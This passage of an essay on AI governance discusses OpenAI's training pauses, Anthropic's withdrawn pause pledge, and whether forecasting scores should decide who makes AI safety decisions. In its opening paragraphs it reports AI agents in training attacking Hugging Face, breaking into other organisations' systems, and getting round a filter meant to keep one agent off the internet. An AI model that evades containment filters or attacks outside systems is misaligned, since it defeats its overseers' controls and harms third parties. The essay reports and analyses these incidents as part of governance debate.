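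OpenAI's training pauses are easier to misread. In July 2026, its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that the company had stopped part of its training for two weeks. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in training got round a filter meant to keep it off the internet and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that OpenAI then paused training and other uses involving tools for its most capable models.

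The wider pause could be a sign of learning. The company had tried a short, partial pause, seen that it wasn't enough and chosen a more expensive one, which it said would last until it was confident in its additional safeguards. But the September incident could also be evidence that the August pause had changed too little, since the agent escaped only 23 days after the largest run restarted. Politicians were also investigating the company by then, and a pause may have been the easiest way to calm them.

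To judge this, an outsider would need to know more than the length of the pause. They would need to know what OpenAI changed before it restarted and how often agents escaped afterwards, per million training runs. Even that rate could mislead, because OpenAI has been searching much harder for incidents. By October it was spending more than $500,000 a day on its review of old runs. A company that searches harder will find more escapes even if its models have become safer, so the comparison is fair only if the search stays the same.

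Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company will have before it develops more dangerous models. The policy used to include a pledge to pause if those safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

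A defender could call this a correction. If the pledge assumed that other companies or governments would adopt similar limits, and they didn't, pausing alone might only let a less careful company take the lead. On this view, Anthropic replaced a promise that would do little good with a policy it could keep. A critic could say that the new policy suited Anthropic's business at a time when the pledge was becoming expensive. People make such promises because they may later be tempted to break them, so finding one hard to keep is a poor reason to drop it.

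Changing a promise is harder to defend than updating a forecast when the evidence changes, because a promise is meant to bind. The strongest evidence in defence of the change would be a document from before 2026 that states the conditions under which Anthropic would give up the pledge. Without one, an evaluator has to rely on what the company does next, and that evidence is mixed. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused some riskier kinds of training for several weeks. It was therefore still willing to stop some work without a pledge. However, the pause was much less than a halt to development, and it came after the company's own models had broken into other organisations' systems. Mowshowitz interprets the share filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow the development of advanced AI on its own and wants the whole industry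 to do so together.

### Objections to selecting by score

Candidates can game a score. A forecaster who wants the best average Brier score should report her true beliefs, but a job candidate wants to beat the others. Suppose two candidates both believe that an event has a 60% chance, and whoever scores better on it gets the post. If both say 60%, they tie. If one honestly says 60%, the other should therefore say 61%. Her expected score is then worse by only 0.0001, but she wins if the event happens, which she believes is 60% likely.

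Using 60 questions and several other steps makes exaggeration less tempting, but a candidate who thinks she is behind still has a reason to gamble. The board can reduce the problem by setting a standard that several people could meet, such as a clear lead over a simple baseline, and then using the other steps to choose among those who meet it. This loses some information because the board ignores differences above the standard.

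Candidates can also copy their forecasts from a betting market or get them from an AI model. The board could forbid this, but a ban would be hard to enforce over three months, and whoever is hired will probably be allowed to use both on the job. If the board allows it, it should score the market and a widely available model on the same questions. A candidate who forecasts no better than either may still be worth hiring, but not for her forecasts.

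A more serious objection is that accuracy doesn't measure integrity. An excellent forecaster who owns shares in an AI company may know exactly how dangerous a model is and release it anyway. The board therefore has to check for conflicts of interest separately, and a good score shouldn't make up for one. The EU's form, for example, required applicants for the scientific panel to declare jobs, consultancies and research funding from the past five years, as well as current investments and relevant interests of close family.

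Good forecasting scores don't make someone's power legitimate either. The people who would suffer from a bad decision about AI mostly have no say in who makes it. Clayton has a kind of authority that no forecaster can earn through accuracy, because he works for an elected president and the Senate confirmed him in his intelligence post. At Anthropic, independent trustees choose most directors, but the founders will have 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and Mowshowitz notes that the founders can overrule the trust if employees support them. He also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The company's president sits on the committee that nominates directors. According to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), shareholder pressure to make profits will test the company's commitment to put humanity first. Trustees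 with perfect forecasting records wouldn't remove that pressure, and might not have the power to resist it.

The scores can make people a little more honest. An executive who wrote in March that a model had a 30% chance of failing its safety tests will find it hard to claim in June that nobody could have expected the failure.

The choice of person may also matter less than how an organisation makes decisions. Using the procedure above to choose between two candidates would improve expected performance by about a third of a standard deviation over a coin toss. In the tournament on existential risk, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's. These figures measure different things, but they suggest that a board with limited time should first make sure whoever it appoints will hear several separate estimates.

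In some bodies, the group's judgement matters more than any one member's. The EU panel can send a formal warning about a model only if a simple majority of its members agree. One bad appointment to a panel of 60 would rarely change the result, so the Commission has less reason than a company to spend four months testing each applicant. It might do better to collect members' separate probability estimates before each vote and score the accuracy of the average.

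Rules can limit the damage a poor decision-maker does, for example by requiring a pause whenever a model fails a certain test. But they work best for situations someone foresaw, and they last only as long as the people in charge keep them. Anthropic had a pause rule of this kind until February 2026. A company's leaders choose which rules to write and when to drop them, and they also decide whose forecasts to ask for and whether to act on those forecasts.
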